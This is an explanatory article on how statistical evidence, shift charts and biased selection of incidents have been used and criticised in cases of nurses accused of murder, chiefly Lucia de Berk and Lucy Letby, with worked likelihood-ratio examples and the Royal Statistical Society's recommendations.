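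None of these methods can correct for a biased list of incidents. According to Gill and colleagues, investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and relied largely on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) adds that several medical experts explicitly classed incidents as suspicious because she had been there. Four missed incidents in the 887 shifts she did not work on the children's ward would change the 1 in 9 million figure to 1 in 30,000, and eight would change it to 1 in 1,889.

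The defence's data had the same kind of flaw. A data set reworked by the philosopher Ton Derksen gave a chance of 1 in 9, but Gill and colleagues later noticed that he had removed every incident the court had not attributed to de Berk.

### Leaving out the deaths in her absence

A hypothetical ward shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a nurse works 200 of the ward's 1,000 shifts. Thirty patients die, 9 of them in her shifts, when we would expect 6. The investigators keep all 9 but drop some of the other 21 deaths as natural. The last column compares the hypothesis that deaths are four times as common in her shifts with the hypothesis that she makes no difference.

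| Deaths in her absence that investigators count | Share of counted deaths in her shifts | Chance of at least 9 in her shifts if she makes no difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 of 30 | 1 in 8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9 of 19 | 1 in 150 | 35 |
| 3 | 9 of 12 | 1 in 16,000 | 930 |
| 0 | 9 of 9 | 1 in 2 million | 3,800 |

The full data favour the innocent hypothesis by 5 to 1, while the last row favours the alternative by 3,800 to 1, although nobody has invented a death or moved one to another shift. The 21 deaths supply the base rate. Dropping them because of who was on duty makes exclusion depend on exposure, which is the worst kind of exclusion rule.

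Investigators who suspect a nurse can exaggerate the rise in suspicious deaths without noticing. Green and colleagues imagine a ward where deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. Reviewers who call 10% of deaths suspicious in both years would find 10 and then 20. If suspicion of the nurse leads them to call 5% suspicious before the hiring and 15% after it, they would find 5 and then 30, which is a sixfold rise instead of a doubling.

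### Even odds of 9 to 1

Meester and colleagues describe a Bayesian calculation that the econometrician Aart de Vos made for de Berk's case. He started with prior odds of guilt of 1 to 100,000. He gave a likelihood ratio of 7,000 to the 14 incidents, 50 to the toxic substances found in two patients, 5 to a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion", and 1/2 to the fact that she never confessed. Multiplying these gives posterior odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%. De Vos meant this as an argument against convicting her, since about 1 in 10 such defendants would be innocent.

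Meester and colleagues object, correctly, that his numbers can hardly be justified, but they make it easy to see what the case depended on. If the toxicology is given no weight, the probability of guilt falls from 90% to 15%. If the diary is given no weight either, it falls to about 3%. The court said it had not relied on statistical calculations, but once it considered one or two murders proven, it treated the others as proven because so many incidents in her shifts were "very improbable". New medical evidence then undermined the proof of those first murders, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

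### What the Royal Statistical Society recommends

Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a particular health worker is a serial killer at about one in millions. Even if a cluster of deaths is a million times as probable under murder as under chance, it could therefore still be more likely to be a coincidence. *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse* (2022) starts from a prior of 1 in a million and arrives at a 0.1% probability of guilt, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

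Ruling out chance doesn't prove murder, because a cluster can also come from sicker patients or a different way of assigning nurses to them. The American nurse Jane Bolding was the primary nurse at 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than 5 in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 100 trillion. A judge acquitted her in 1988 because the statistics were evidence only that she was present.

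The eight recommendations in the 2022 report follow from these problems. Investigators should consult professional statisticians and take advice from a panel of specialists independent of both the suspect and the hospital, since managers may prefer to blame deaths on a murderer rather than on staffing problems. They should identify confounding factors and measure their effects before blaming anyone. Experts such as pathologists and toxicologists should not be told anything irrelevant to their question, including whether the suspect was on duty. Witnesses should report the size of an effect as well as its P-value, and explain what a P-value means. Where an investigation has gone wrong, courts should hear from independent statisticians and perhaps from experts on cognitive bias. The last recommendation is joint training for lawyers and statisticians.

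Blinding is the most contested of these. American forensic pathologists have argued that the context of a death is always potentially relevant to its cause. In Bayesian terms they have a point, since the presence of a suspected killer at the bedside raises the probability of murder. But the court will also count her presence as evidence, so if the pathologist has already used it to label the death suspicious, it is counted twice. The pathologist can avoid this by reporting only how much more probable the medical findings are under murder than under natural death.

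The report treats clusters as having some value as evidence. Doctors first suspected the English GP Harold Shipman because an unusual number of his patients were dying. Police then found altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives, and a jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000. If investigators look hard for such evidence and find none, that counts in the suspect's favour.

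### The shift chart in the Letby case

Lucy Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. Jurors saw a chart showing which of 38 nurses had been on duty for each of 25 suspicious events. The chart marked only Letby as on duty for all 25.

In *Critique of "Use of roster charts in the investigation and prosecution"* (2026), the statistician Richard Gill, a co-author of the 2022 report, describes how the chart was made. Hospital staff nominated about 61 events, presumably chosen by the consultants who already suspected Letby. Dewi Evans, a retired paediatrician, picked out the ones he found suspicious. Hospital doctors later added cases involving insulin, and 25 events remained after revisions. The prosecution said that these were all the truly suspicious events and that one nurse turned out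 to have attended every one.

The chart's value as evidence depends on how reviewers chose 25 of the 61 events. Suppose a nurse works a quarter of all shifts. If reviewers chose the 25 without knowing who was on duty, the chance that she was at all of them by coincidence is less than 1 in a million billion. If they kept events because she was there, her column would be full whether she was guilty or innocent, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. But she would still need to have been at 25 or more of the 61 events, when we would expect about 15. The chance of that happening by coincidence is about 1 in 225, so biased selection alone does not fully explain the chart.

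John O'Quigley, also a statistician, argued that nurses' workloads vary so much that another nurse could easily have had a similar chart. In the model he fitted, each nurse has a 1.3% chance of attending about 25 of the 61 events, so the chance that at least one of 38 nurses would is about 40%. Gill agrees that the chart is misleading and calls it "fake evidence which should not have been shown to jurors", but he rejects O'Quigley's argument. Gill could not reproduce the fit. The other 37 nurses' totals vary less than the model predicts, because each shift needs a limited number of nurses with a given qualification. O'Quigley also filled in the 36 missing rows as if they had gone missing at random, which is hard to reconcile with his own thesis that investigators removed them because of who was on duty.

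Gill argues that Letby was rostered more often on dangerous shifts because of her qualifications and her willingness to fill gaps. If that raised her chance of being on duty at any one nominated event from 25% to 35%, the chance of her attending at least 25 of the 61 events would rise from 1 in 225 to about 1 in 5. This explanation could be tested with the complete chart of events, along with each baby's condition and the nurses' qualifications.

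He also reproduces a graph by Peter Elston in which small changes in babies' birthweight and gestational age account for the hospital's rise in deaths. Elston adjusted those factors for particular years, so the graph shows only that sicker babies could explain the rise.

### The other evidence against Letby

The prosecution had evidence besides the chart. Medical witnesses testified that some babies had collapsed because somebody injected air into their bloodstream. Blood tests on two babies appeared to show that they had received insulin nobody had prescribed. Police also found notes in Letby's handwriting. One included the words "I am evil I did this", but she had also written that she had done nothing wrong. A distressed nurse under suspicion might well write such things, and de Vos gave de Berk's diary entry a ratio of only 5.

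The insulin tests matter most, because their results don't depend on who was on duty. Suppose 1 nurse in a million is a poisoner, so the odds that a group of 38 nurses includes one are about 1 to 26,000. If an unpoisoned baby gives a result that suggests poisoning 1 time in 1,000, two independent results multiply those odds by up to a million, to about 38 to 1 in favour of a poisoner. If it happens 1 time in 100, the odds are still about 2.6 to 1 against. Letby's defenders dispute that this type of test can establish poisoning.

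Even a proven poisoning would not show who did it. Suppose each of the 38 nurses is equally likely beforehand to be the poisoner. For a nurse who works a quarter of the shifts, being on duty for both poisonings would raise that probability from about 3% to about 30%. That is far from proof, but it is a much higher starting point than 1 in a million for weighing the rest of the evidence. So jurors who trusted the insulin results had good reason to take the other deaths more seriously, and anyone who doubts those results should also doubt much of the other evidence.

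As of December 2026, Lucy Letby's convictions stand. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* covers the September findings of a public inquiry, whose chair described a "complete failure" to protect the babies. The inquiry assumed Letby was guilty, so its findings are not further evidence of her guilt.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal, is reviewing Lucy Letby's convictions. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the commission instructed the Metropolitan Police in July to make enquiries, and the force opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Officers are reportedly examining an email in which a key prosecution witness gave an account that differs from his trial evidence.

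On 20 November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) says they cited alleged disclosure failures and reported clinical safety concerns involving Peter Hindmarsh, the prosecution's insulin expert.
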